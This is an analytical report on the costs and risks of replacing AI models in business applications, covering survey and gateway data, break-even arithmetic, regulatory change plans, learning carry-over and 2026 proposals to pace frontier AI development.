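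Some companies also fine-tune a model, training it further on their own examples. The effects of this training do not automatically carry over to a replacement model. Ren Zhang, the global head of AI product at the payments company PayPal, said the company had changed the model in an application "many times". PayPal tried fine-tuning on its shopping agent, which helps customers compare goods and order them, after switching the agent to a smaller model that responds more quickly. Accuracy improved, but not enough. PayPal did this work before the agent reached customers, so it is better evidence about fine-tuning than about replacing a model already in use. The company later decided to fine-tune less, partly because it would have to repeat the work for each new model and needed a specialist team to do it.

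*Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026), the source of Zhang's account, also quotes Ben Kus, chief technology officer of Box, a document-management company. Kus said that executives often wrongly assume a newer model will give better results. Engineers tailor their software to the model they started with, and "a new model just maybe acts differently". In Kus's experience, the choice of harness affects results more than the choice among current frontier models, so Box tests models and harnesses in combination.

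Replacing a model can raise costs even if the price per token stays the same. The technology publisher O'Reilly (2026) points out that Claude Opus 4.7 divides text into more tokens than its predecessor did. Customers pay by the token, so the same work costs more.

### What companies report about their swaps

The best figures on replacing models come from an October 2026 survey by VentureBeat, a technology news site, of people who work on AI for companies with at least 100 employees. Marshall reports that 47 per cent worked for companies that had replaced the model in an existing production application within the previous year.

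Of the respondents whose companies had swapped models, 70 per cent said the swap took at least a few weeks of engineering work beyond changing the model itself, including 36 per cent who said it took more than a month. Another 13 per cent said it took almost no effort.

The new model performed at least as well as the old one for 55 per cent of respondents. The other 45 per cent said either that performance had dropped and the company had to rework the application, or that the company had gone back to the original model. The published figure combines these two outcomes, so a company that spent two weeks reworking its application and ended up with a better system counts the same as one that went back to the original model.

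The October survey was probably small. VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* reports 101 respondents for the June survey on running agents and notes that the samples are self-selected. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) reports that 162 companies named a main platform for their agents in August. If the October survey also had 162 respondents, about 76 of them reported on a swap, and sampling error alone could put the true share anywhere from about 34 to 56 per cent, compared with the reported 45 per cent. People who had struggled with a swap may also have been more willing to answer. The share was about the same in September, which makes a chance result less likely but doesn't rule out bias from self-selection.

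VentureBeat did not ask why companies had swapped models, whether the new model was cheaper or which parts of the application needed work. A company that switches models to save money may expect some loss of quality, so the 45 per cent does not show that newer frontier models often perform worse. The finding that most swaps take weeks is more reliable, because it would hold even if the true share were 15 points lower than reported.

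### Why traffic can move faster than applications

Data from Vercel, an American company that hosts web applications, seem to contradict the survey. Vercel runs an AI gateway, software that passes requests from a customer's applications to the model developers. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models*, reports that models in Vercel's data have a half-life of six weeks and that most traffic goes to models less than two months old.

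Usage can shift to a different model within weeks. In its first four days, Claude Fable 5 received 22 requests for every 100 that went to Anthropic's established Claude Opus 4.8, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, took 76 per cent of its model family's June tokens in about two weeks. Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026) shows that the share of all tokens going to models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, rose from under 1 per cent to 17 per cent in a month.

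Part of the explanation is growth. If "half-life" has its usual meaning here, a model's share of traffic halves in six weeks. A model's share also falls when new applications start out on newer models, even if no existing application leaves it. The gateway's traffic grew by 29 per cent in June 2026. For a model whose own traffic stays constant:

time for its share to halve = ln 2 ÷ ln 1.29 ≈ 2.7 months, or about 12 weeks

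Growth at that rate would therefore account for about half of the speed implied by a six-week half-life. The rest must come from applications sending less work to older models.

Organisations can try a new model without a swap of the kind VentureBeat asked about. Among applications with at least a million requests, most use 11 or more models, while the smallest applications typically use one, according to Vercel. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* found that high-volume workloads used more than 30 models on average. An application that already uses 30 models can try another on a small share of its requests and increase that share if the results are good. Many trials end quickly. According to Vercel, 18.1 per cent of paying teams used Claude Sonnet 5.5 within two weeks of its release on 28 September 2026, but about four in ten of the teams that tried it in the first week did not return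 in the second.

Counting tokens also gives most weight to the largest users. If nine applications each send a million tokens a day and keep their old model, while a tenth sends 91 million and changes model on launch day, 91 per cent of the traffic moves even though only one application in ten has switched. In June, back-office agents, which probably include agents like the manufacturer's, accounted for only 5 per cent of Vercel's tokens and 14 per cent of spending. They could all have kept the same model without much effect on the token total.

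Customers choose a gateway largely because it makes models easy to change, so they are unlikely to be typical. Other records show older models lasting longer. Langfuse (2025), which makes software for monitoring AI applications, found that GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o together accounted for 41 per cent of use in the year to September 2025, although OpenAI had released both by July 2024. More than a year later, in November 2026, the data company Databricks still gave GPT-5 Nano, a small model from August 2025, its own line in a chart of use by thousands of enterprises, which suggests that many had kept it.

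Much of the movement was towards cheaper models. Open-weight models processed 56 per cent of tokens on Vercel's gateway in August, up from 29 per cent in June, while the average price per token fell by 23.2 per cent (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*). On OpenRouter, another gateway, Tunguz found that 84 per cent of tokens went to models below the state of the art. Rapid switching between models is therefore poor evidence that organisations are absorbing the newest capabilities, and some of it shows that they have learned which work doesn't need them.

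### When a swap pays for itself

A swap pays for itself if the new model brings in more than the swap cost before the company replaces that model too:

monthly gain × months until the next swap > cost of the swap

Suppose three engineers, who each cost the company $4,000 a week, spend five weeks replacing one model with another. The swap costs $60,000, so if the new model saves $15,000 a month, the company breaks even after four months. If the company swaps again after three months, it will have saved only $45,000 and lost $15,000 overall, even though the new model was better than the old one in every way.

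A saving of this size could come from price alone. Marshall reports that Fable 5.2 costs 20 per cent less per token than the version it replaced, so a company spending $75,000 a month on the older version would save $15,000. But if the new model needed 25 per cent more tokens for the same work, the saving would disappear (0.8 × 1.25 = 1).

The rule should also allow for failure. If one swap in five ends with a return to the old model, the average gain falls to $12,000 a month and the company breaks even after five months instead of four. But some of the work may make the next swap cheaper. If $20,000 of the cost goes on tests that the engineers can reuse, saving $20,000 next time, the gain only has to cover the remaining $40,000, which it would do within three months.

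For a small application, it may be best to replace the model only when its developer forces the change. The manufacturer expected its invoice agent's undetected errors to cost $10,000 a year. A model that made half as many would save $5,000 a year, so a $60,000 swap would take 12 years to pay for itself. This agent is simpler than most, so its swap should cost less, but even a $6,000 swap would take more than 14 months to pay for itself, about as long as Sonnet 4.5 was available.

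### Skipping versions, pinning and routing

A company that skips a release saves the cost of a swap but goes without the improvement until its next swap. Suppose a new model comes out every three months, each is worth $15,000 a month more than the last, and a swap costs $60,000 however many versions it skips. A company that takes every second release is up to date half the time and one version behind the other half, so it gives up an average of $7,500 a month.

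| The company swaps at | Swap cost per month | Gain given up per month | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every release | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Every second release | $10,000 | $7,500 | $17,500 |
| Every third release | $6,667 | $15,000 | $21,667 |
| Every fourth release | $5,000 | $22,500 | $27,500 |

Taking every second release is cheapest here, though not by much. If skipping a version made the next swap harder and raised its cost to $75,000, the two schedules would cost the same. Waiting a full year is the most expensive choice in the table because the missed improvements add up. Real releases are less regular. One may bring nothing useful and the next may make a new task possible, so running a quick test on each release makes more sense than following a fixed schedule.

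Pinning a model version until it is retired suits an application that already works well and would gain little from a better model. It also keeps the company's test results valid for longer. Sudhanshu Bist, a vice-president of engineering at the freelance marketplace Upwork, said at a VentureBeat event that in an open-source coding challenge he would let a small model finish what a larger one had started, but that in production he would "probably stick to the existing model". The risk is that the people who built the application may no longer be working on it when the version retires, so a company should try swapping in a new model well before then.

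Routing sends each request to one of several models, usually based on the task's difficulty. Upwork sends repeated, well-defined work, such as matching freelancers to jobs, to smaller models that it has tuned for the purpose, and open-ended work to larger ones. Adobe's marketing agent uses a cheap model to choose the relevant background and a larger one for the main task. The trade publication CXM (2026) reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase nearly halved its AI spending, while use kept growing, by making cheaper models the default for its staff, who could still choose any model. The change mainly affected tools that employees use directly. A programmer who gets a poor answer can try another model, but a customer of an automated service can't.

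With routing, a company can introduce a new model gradually, beginning with the tasks where mistakes would do the least harm. It also has more to test, because it must evaluate each model on the tasks that model receives, as well as the rule that chooses between models. Varun Talwar, a co-founder of Tetrate, which sells automatic routing, admitted that Tetrate was not yet "fully there" in knowing which model suits which task. Its customers start with one team and make automatic routing the default only if the answers are as good as before and costs have fallen.

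### When a model disappears without warning

A company can plan for a model's retirement date, but it can also lose access to a model suddenly. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Claude Fable 5, a US export-control directive covering the model took effect, and Anthropic suspended access to comply. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and access resumed on 1 July, according to Vercel's figures for that month. Customers were without the model for 19 days.

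Most of them had probably only begun to try it, and Opus 4.8 was still available. The same order three months later could have stopped applications that companies depended on. Suppose an application saves a company $100,000 a month with the new model and $85,000 with the old one. If the application stops working for 19 days, the company loses about $63,000. If the company can go back to the old model the same day, it loses about $9,500 over the same period.

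To keep the old model as a fallback, engineers have to keep its instructions, settings and tests after the swap, and check now and then that it still works with the company's current systems. This also helps the company undo a swap that goes badly. A fallback from the same developer may not be enough, because an order or a technical fault could affect several of its models at once. A second developer's model gives better protection but needs its own harness and tests, which is a large expense for something the company hopes never to use. If the manufacturer's clerks still remember how to pay invoices by hand, having them do so for 19 days would be cheaper than maintaining a second developer's model.

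### Approving changes in advance

In regulated fields, a company may also need permission to change models. An American medical device manufacturer normally has to get a significant change authorised before selling the modified device, which is impractical for software that improves every few months. In December 2022, Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve planned changes together with the device. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" and can then make the changes it covers without a new application. The FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024.

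A plan has three parts. The first describes the intended changes, such as retraining a fracture-detection model to work with images from a new scanner. The second is a protocol for developing, testing and releasing each change, including the results it must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. If the retrained model misses the required accuracy, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. Similarly, under the European Union's AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn in use do not count as substantial modifications if the provider planned and documented them at the initial assessment.

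These rules suit a manufacturer that retrains its own model better than one that rents a frontier model. A manufacturer that does its own training can describe the next round in some detail, but nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can say how their next model will differ from the current one. A plan could instead specify the tests that any replacement has to pass. A regulator would need great confidence in those tests to accept such a plan, because a new general-purpose model may fail in ways they do not cover.

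Organisations outside medicine can use the same method without a regulator's approval. The manufacturer could decide now that a new model may replace the old one if it makes no more errors than the old one on the archived invoices, proposes payments alongside the clerks for two weeks without a serious mistake, and starts with a lower spending limit. The manufacturer would also name the person who decides and keep the old version ready for a month. Writing this down before a release makes it harder to lower the standard because an engineer is enthusiastic or the old model is about to be retired. It also makes each swap more routine and less work than the one before.

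### The argument over short lifespans

In September 2026, the research firm Gartner complained about how short the lifespans of AI models have become. Short lifespans are hardest on organisations with slow approval processes. If a hospital takes six months to test and approve a system built on a model that lasts 14 months, it gets at most eight months of use and has to begin approving the successor after only two of them. Business software often stays in use for many years, so the hospital is unlikely to have budgeted or staffed for such frequent approvals.

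Anthropic said in November 2025 that it retires models because the cost and complexity of keeping them available grow roughly in line with the number it offers. A model with few remaining users still occupies chips that could run a newer one. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, but customers can't send requests to a model in storage. Old models can also be less safe to use. If newer models resist prompt injection better, a company that keeps an old agent for stability remains more vulnerable to those attacks.

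Newer models may also do the same work for less money. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, an edition of the newsletter Data Points, reports that Opus 5 matches Fable 5 on many tasks and costs half as much to run. Most customers would welcome the saving, but a developer that had to keep every old model running might be slower to offer it.

A developer could settle the disagreement by offering longer support at a higher price. Software companies already sell extended support for old operating systems to customers that could not upgrade in time. A hospital might pay extra for a model that stays the same for three years to avoid repeating its approval process two or three times. The developer could then see from its sales how many customers value stability enough to pay for the chips it requires.

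## Whether fast releases limit learning from experience

If a hospital used the same model for three years, it would need fewer approvals, and its staff would have three years to find out how the model fails. With a new model every two or three months, they may have to start again before they have learned much. How much they lose depends on carry-over, the share of what an organisation learned with one model that still holds for the next.

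Lessons about the work should still hold after the model is replaced, because they don't depend on it. The manufacturer with the invoice agent may learn, for example, that one supplier sends every bill twice, or that clerks check payments properly only when there are few of them. Lessons about how one model fails may not carry over. If the agent reads 03/04 on a British invoice as 4 March, the engineers can add an instruction about dates and the clerks can watch for the mistake. The next model may read dates correctly but confuse two suppliers with similar names, and the clerks will still be watching for date errors.

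A firm can make a lesson last longer by building it into systems that don't depend on a particular model. If the accounts system blocks a second payment of the same invoice, that check will still work when the firm changes models. A warning about duplicates in the agent's instructions may have no effect on a new model if it was worded to suit the old one.

### The theory of learning by doing

Economists call improvement through practice "learning by doing". *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology* (Jovanovic and Nyarko, 1996) models a person who learns this way and can also switch technologies. The person doesn't know at first how best to use a technology. They learn a little more with each use, so their productivity rises, but only up to a limit set by that technology. Long-run productivity growth therefore requires them to keep moving to better technologies. Each move makes some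 of their expertise useless for a time, and a bigger technological leap makes more of it useless.

Practice still matters despite the ceiling. In a companion paper, *A Bayesian Learning Model Fitted to a Variety of Empirical Learning Curves*, Jovanovic and Nyarko (1995) point out that the gains from experience on a single process have been huge in some activities.

The model implies that someone very skilled with the old technology may do best never to switch, and so stops improving. Someone with little skill has less to lose, may switch repeatedly, and can end up ahead, as the working-paper version explains (Jovanovic and Nyarko (1994), in *Learning By Doing and the Choice of Technology*). Cohen and Levinthal emphasised how existing knowledge helps a firm absorb more, but in this model expertise in the old technology gives a firm a reason to refuse the new one.

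An insurer that has spent two years fitting its claims agent to one model is like the skilled person, while a startup with no agent yet is like the beginner. But the insurer rents its model, so it has to switch when the developer retires the model after 14 to 20 months, however much expertise it loses. Switching is expensive, but it keeps the insurer from settling permanently on an old technology.

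### How an aircraft maker lost experience

Lockheed built 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners between 1970 and 1984, and Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, obtained the direct labour hours for each one. The 112th plane, built in the fifth year of production, took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first, but the hours then rose. An ordinary learning curve cannot explain the rise because it measures experience by the number of planes already built, which never falls.

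Benkard let experience fade:

experience this month = δ × last month's experience + planes built last month

The best estimate of δ was 0.96 a month, so about 61 per cent (0.96¹²) of the experience Lockheed had at the start of a year was left at the end. Adding forgetting to the model removed more than three quarters of the error left by the ordinary learning curve. Benkard also tested whether a strike or the cost of changing the rate of production could explain the rise, and neither did. A firm can lose experience without any of its workers forgetting what they learned. Lockheed laid off workers when orders fell and often couldn't rehire them. Under union seniority rules, one vacancy could move as many as ten people into jobs they had to learn.

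In 1978 Lockheed began building a new variant with a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors and a different galley. Experience with the earlier versions counted for only about 70 per cent as much on the new variant, although the same plants built both. Benkard estimates that doubling experience cut the hours per plane by 35 to 40 per cent, so a workforce left with 70 per cent of its usable experience needs roughly 25 to 30 per cent more hours per plane.

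The 70 per cent figure is less certain than the rate of forgetting, because it varied more when Benkard changed the details of his statistical model. It also doesn't transfer directly to AI, since building aircraft depends on manual skill and paying invoices with an agent doesn't. But the amount of experience lost after a modest change to the product does seem relevant. Benkard regards 70 per cent as an upper limit on how much experience would carry over to an entirely different aircraft. By analogy, a firm might expect to lose more when it switches to another developer's model than when it adopts the next version from the same developer.

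### A simple model of carry-over

The effect of frequent swaps is easier to see with made-up numbers. Suppose a firm gains one unit of experience a month, swaps models every L months and keeps a share r of its experience each time. If its stock just before a swap is S, it has rS just after the swap and gains L more before the next. The stock settles where these balance:

S = rS + L, so S = L ÷ (1 − r)

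| Share kept at each swap (r) | Stock before a yearly swap | Stock before a quarterly swap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.875 | 96 | 24 |

If two firms keep the same share of their experience at each swap, the one that swaps quarterly has a quarter as much experience as the one that swaps yearly. But the share kept can matter as much as the timing. A firm that swaps quarterly and keeps 87.5 per cent reaches the same 24 units as one that swaps yearly and keeps half. Its stock also never falls below 21 units, while the other firm's drops to 12 every year.

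If experience also fades by 4 per cent a month, as it did at Lockheed, waiting to change models brings less benefit. With r at 0.5, a firm that changes models yearly then reaches about 14 units and one that changes quarterly reaches about 5, so the yearly changer's advantage shrinks from four times to less than three. A firm with high staff turnover should therefore expect less benefit from keeping an old model.

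The model wrongly treats all experience as equally useful. A month spent learning which payments need approval could be more useful than a year spent learning how one AI model handles dates. It also assumes that the firm learns at a steady rate, but most people learn fastest at the start.

### What is known about carry-over between models

There seems to be no published measurement of r for frontier models, but two findings bear on it. Schubert found that firms that made changes for remote work later showed more interest in generative AI, so lessons about organising work can carry over even between quite different technologies. Among Claude Code users, the longest stretches of unsupervised work grew smoothly across several model releases. If users had lost confidence with every new model, those stretches would probably have shortened each time.

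The evidence on model-specific lessons is less encouraging. Swapping models led to rework or a return to the old model for 45 per cent of respondents in VentureBeat's survey, who had evidently learned some things that didn't fit the new one. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future systems. That remark concerns making models safe rather than using them in a business, but customers also have reason to be cautious, since they know less about the next model than its developer does.

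A firm that logs its agent's mistakes could estimate with little effort how much of its experience carries over to a new model. Suppose the manufacturer's clerks find 40 mistakes in the first two months after a swap, and 28 are of kinds already in the log. Old lessons then cover about 70 per cent of the new model's failures. The true share is probably lower, because people find more of the mistakes they already look for. Having someone check a random sample of payments without seeing the log would reduce that bias.

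### Finding rare failures together

Some failures are too rare for one firm to learn about before it changes models. A firm that runs 200 tasks a week needs 15 weeks to collect the 3,000 trials without a failure that the 3 ÷ n rule requires to show a failure rate below one in 1,000. If the firm adopts every new version its developer releases, it has only nine to eleven weeks with each, so it never collects enough trials on any of them.

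Fifty such firms together handle 10,000 tasks a week, so they reach 3,000 in about two days. Pooling also lets them share the checking. At five minutes a task, each firm would spend five hours checking instead of 250.

The greater benefit of pooling reports is that it helps firms recognise a recurring failure. If an agent makes a particular mistake once in 10,000 tasks, a firm that runs 2,000 tasks in ten weeks has an 18 per cent chance of seeing it. Among 50 such firms, about nine will see it, nearly all of them only once or twice. Each of the nine may correct the mistake and attribute it to chance. Only somebody with all the reports would notice that the agent had failed in the same way about ten times.

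Pooling results across firms works only if the firms use agents in comparable ways, because the model version, harness, permissions and type of task all affect how an agent fails. Writing 3,000 insurance letters without a failure is little evidence that an agent will handle invoices reliably. Even among firms that all pay invoices, the pooled failure rate is an average that may not fit each firm. A rate of one in 1,000 across 50 equally busy firms could mean that 49 never have a failure and the last has one in every 20 tasks, perhaps because its old accounts system returns the wrong order numbers. Each firm still needs a small test of its own to find out whether its failure rate is unusually high.

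Reports also need to include how many similar tasks the firm had run. Ten reports of duplicate payments show that agents can make this mistake, but not whether it happens once in a thousand payments or once in a million. A useful report would give this number along with the model version, the agent's permissions, what went wrong and how somebody noticed.

### Where firms can report incidents

Aviation has shown that sharing reports of incidents can work. Since the 1970s, American pilots and air traffic controllers have sent confidential reports of near misses to a system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. Most channels for reporting AI incidents serve other purposes. The AI Incident Database is public, but it relies heavily on press coverage, which favours dramatic cases. The European Union's AI Act provides for suppliers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such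 as a death or serious damage to property, to national authorities. Neither channel will record a small error such as an agent paying a $300 invoice twice.

Newer arrangements have even less to do with ordinary deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, welcomes White House steps to set up an incident hotline between the United States and China (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He had earlier proposed that outside evaluators with employee-like access work inside each frontier developer and report incidents, among other duties (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Such evaluators could see what a model does during training and in the developer's own use, but not a customer's records, such as a manufacturer's ledger.

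A developer has logs from many customers, but it often can't tell that an action was wrong, because the evidence is in the customer's records. A company that sells the same invoice agent to hundreds of firms can spot errors more easily, since its customers use one harness and complain to one support desk, but it has a commercial reason not to share what it finds. A trade association or an insurer that covers losses from agents might be more willing to collect reports. Firms would probably want confidentiality first, because a report that an agent paid a forged invoice could embarrass the firm and help other fraudsters.

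### Harms that take time to appear

Pooling experience across organisations doesn't shorten the wait for outcomes that take months or years to appear. Fifty lenders could use the same model to approve 10,000 loans in a week, but none of those borrowers can miss a sixth monthly payment until about six months later. By then, a lender that changes models every quarter will have replaced the model twice. The developer will probably have retired the model before the lender can find out how many borrowers default within two years.

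A lender that replaces its AI model can keep some of what it learned from the old one by storing each application with its outcome. When a new model comes out, staff can run it on the old applications and see whether it would have approved the borrowers who later defaulted. Repayment records stay useful after the old model is retired because they describe the borrowers rather than the model. However, the lender does not know whether the applicants the old model rejected would have repaid, so if that model wrongly turned away a whole group of good borrowers, the records would not show the mistake.

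Other slow harms leave nothing to replay. A programmer who lets agents write all the code may be unable to find a serious fault three years later. Code that works today may prove hard to update when tax rules change. Criminals need time to discover what an agent will accept, so a first month without incidents is weak evidence about the tenth. A firm can't get evidence of these harms any sooner, but it can reduce its exposure by expanding such uses slowly, even when early results are good.

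### The case for gradual public release

OpenAI has long argued that releasing models in steps, which it calls iterative deployment, helps people learn to live with them. In an early statement, OpenAI wrote that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand AI, adapt the economy and write regulation while the stakes are fairly low. It wanted "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration".

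The later *How we think about safety and alignment* bases the argument on OpenAI's view of how AI progresses. The company now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. It therefore concludes that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". If progress instead came in one sudden jump, developers could only practise for the jump, and it would make sense to treat today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to need. OpenAI says it took that approach with GPT-2, an early language model that it at first withheld for fear of misuse.

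The claim that using a model reveals problems that tests miss has good support. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a new model exposed failures that existing tests had not caught, so the company paused access and built new tests. Because this was monitored use by the company's own staff, it supports a small first stage more strongly than a quick public release.

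According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. He argued that the new account biases OpenAI towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Evidence of slow harms would rarely meet that standard, because it takes longest to appear.

A separate objection is that iterative deployment is sound in principle but may no longer have time to work. A developer can apply a lesson to the next model only by learning it before that model is finished. If a flaw takes five months to come to light and a developer releases a model every two months, two successors are already on sale, possibly with the same flaw. Micah Carroll, who works on misaligned AI at OpenAI, expects new models every couple of weeks that significantly raise the consequences of misuse and misalignment, and worries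 that efforts to reduce the risks may not keep up. Carroll was commenting in a personal capacity beneath the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Another signatory, Edward Hughes of the company Inherent, wrote that it takes time to understand how many people use advanced AI systems together.

### Whether small steps are safer than large ones

Defenders of frequent releases can reply that less frequent releases would bring larger jumps. Jovanovic and Nyarko's theory supports them, since a larger jump destroys more expertise. In the carry-over model, if a year's progress taken in one jump makes half of a firm's experience useless, the same progress in four equal steps with compounding losses preserves about 84 per cent at each step (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.5). A firm that swaps models every quarter then reaches about 19 units of experience before each swap, compared with 24 for a firm that swaps once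 a year. Averaged over the whole year, the two are almost level, at about 17 and 18 units.

In that case how much a firm knows depends on the total amount of change in a year and hardly at all on the number of releases. Small steps also keep knowledge from falling as far, which the averages don't show. The quarterly firm never has less than about 16 units, while the yearly firm falls to 12 just after its swap, when mistakes are most likely.

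The reply fails if releases become more frequent without becoming smaller. If each quarterly model differs from the last as much as a yearly one used to, the firm loses half its experience four times a year and has only 6 units before each swap. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors. If so, frequent releases would reflect faster progress, and splitting that progress into smaller releases would not restore the lost experience.

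Small changes between releases don't shorten the search for rare failures unless tests of the old model count towards the new one. Those tests might count in part when the change is slight, but a firm can't be sure that it is slight until it has tested the new model.

### Proposals to slow the sequence

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support international work on technical methods to "deliberately pace" automated AI research and on rules for applying those methods. They did not call for an immediate slowdown. They argued that each company and country is under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone.

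In a September essay, Amodei went further, proposing embedded evaluators, agreed limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei also tries to answer an old objection to slowing down, that nobody knew what to do with the extra time. Amodei argues that models in 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Amodei believes that an extra year or two spent on safety research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. This argument is mainly about what developers themselves would learn.

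In November Amodei outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and broader limits on the pace of frontier development. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and the broader limits would block the training or deployment of models whose safety had not kept up with their capability. Amodei still considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable.

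The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to help build the next one. The limit covers only the developer's own research, so it would allow the developer to sell the model to an insurer on the first day. If the wait slowed the next model, customers would gain some time to learn the current one, but only as a side effect.

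Anthropic has adopted a shorter version. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days, which it may later extend, and has put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Parekh adds that safety and security work is exempt from the 14-day wait.

Some critics think this is far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when the only safe course is to stop. Häggström assumes, optimistically, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would add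 up to between 12 and 18 months, near the low end of the year or two that Amodei hoped for. Both totals overstate the slowdown, because developers could continue their research with older models while they waited.

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on science and technology, objects to the November plan from the other side. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and startups can't, and said it would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. Limiting the rules to frontier companies would address much of his objection, but safety advocates also worry about small models, since anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards.

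Sacks argued in September that the leading companies were free to slow down without the government's help. In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he says they need neither an exemption from competition law nor an approval system, because product liability and the market already constrain them. The letter's signatories would answer that a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals. Liability is also weak against harms that develop slowly, because a court can act only once the damage is visible and someone can trace it to a model, which the developer may have retired by then.

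In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but questions whether the industry should police itself. Karpf notes that in September Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit agreed among the leaders could protect their position as well as everyone's safety. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, also supports limits, but on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to VandeHei and Allen, the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House by early December, but there were no new laws.

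One of Anthropic's voluntary steps does affect customers directly. Parekh reports that the company has paused general releases of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse. An insurer that uses Fable 5.2 may have more time with it before a successor appears, although Anthropic did not pause for that reason and its competitors can still release models. Even if no developer or government slows down, the insurer can pin its current version and keep learning from it until the retirement date.

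## Whether capability can outrun the ability to use it

An insurer that stays with one model version keeps what it has learned but falls further behind the best available models. Whether it can keep up depends on how fast the frontier moves and how fast the insurer can follow. In the 1960s two economists used a simple model of this kind of catching up to explain how education helps countries adopt new technology.

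### Following at a distance

Nelson and Phelps (1965), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion and Economic Growth*, assumed that a follower improves faster the further behind it is, because it has more to copy, and that education raises the speed at which it closes the gap:

yearly increase in A = c × (T − A)

Here T is the frontier level of technology, A is the level the follower uses, and c is the rate at which the follower closes the gap. For an organisation, c corresponds to absorptive capacity. If c is 0.35 a year and the frontier stays fixed, the follower closes half the gap in about two years.

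Now suppose the frontier grows at a steady rate g. A follower just behind it has little to copy, so it improves slowly and loses ground. A follower far behind improves quickly and gains ground. In both cases the distance settles where follower and frontier grow at the same rate, which happens when c × (T − A) = g × A. Dividing both sides by c × A gives the size of the gap at that point:

(T − A) ÷ A = g ÷ c

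The follower's level is then c ÷ (c + g) of the frontier's. If the frontier doubles every year, g is ln 2, or about 0.69, and a follower with c at 0.35 ends up at about a third of the frontier. If the frontier doubles every six months, the follower ends up at about a fifth and would have to double c to get back to a third.

Measured in time, though, the gap shrinks as the frontier speeds up. A follower at a third of a frontier that doubles every year is about 19 months behind. A follower at a fifth of a frontier that doubles every six months is about 14 months behind. A firm can therefore use newer technology than it used to and still leave a larger share of the available capability unused. In this model, a faster frontier widens the proportional gap but always makes the follower advance faster too.

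### Dropping out of the chase

Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, compare this model with a "logistic" version, in which a very distant frontier is harder to learn from:

growth rate of A = growth from own innovation + c × (1 − A ÷ T)

The bracket can never exceed 1, so a follower cannot grow faster than its own innovation rate plus c, however far behind it is. If that sum is less than g, the follower falls behind without limit. The table shows where followers that do not innovate themselves end up, as a share of the frontier.

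| c per year | Nelson–Phelps, frontier doubles yearly | Nelson–Phelps, doubles every six months | Logistic, doubles yearly | Logistic, doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 34% | 20% | Falls towards 0 | Falls towards 0 |
| 1 | 59% | 42% | 31% | Falls towards 0 |
| 2 | 74% | 59% | 65% | 31% |

In the logistic version, a follower with c = 1 keeps up with a frontier that doubles yearly but drops out when the doubling time falls to six months. This is close to what Cohen and Levinthal called lockout, except that here a firm can be locked out just because the frontier speeds up, with no change in its own abilities.

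Benhabib and Spiegel compared the two versions using productivity growth in 84 countries between 1960 and 1995, and the logistic one fit the data better. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to keep pace with the United States. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. Most of the 27 eventually rose above the threshold by educating their people, and by 1995 only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were below it, even though it had risen slightly. The paper is a preliminary draft, and it tests the threshold on the same data used to estimate it, so the 22 out of 27 is weaker evidence than it looks. National productivity also grows by a few per cent a year at most, far more slowly than any rate of progress people report for AI.

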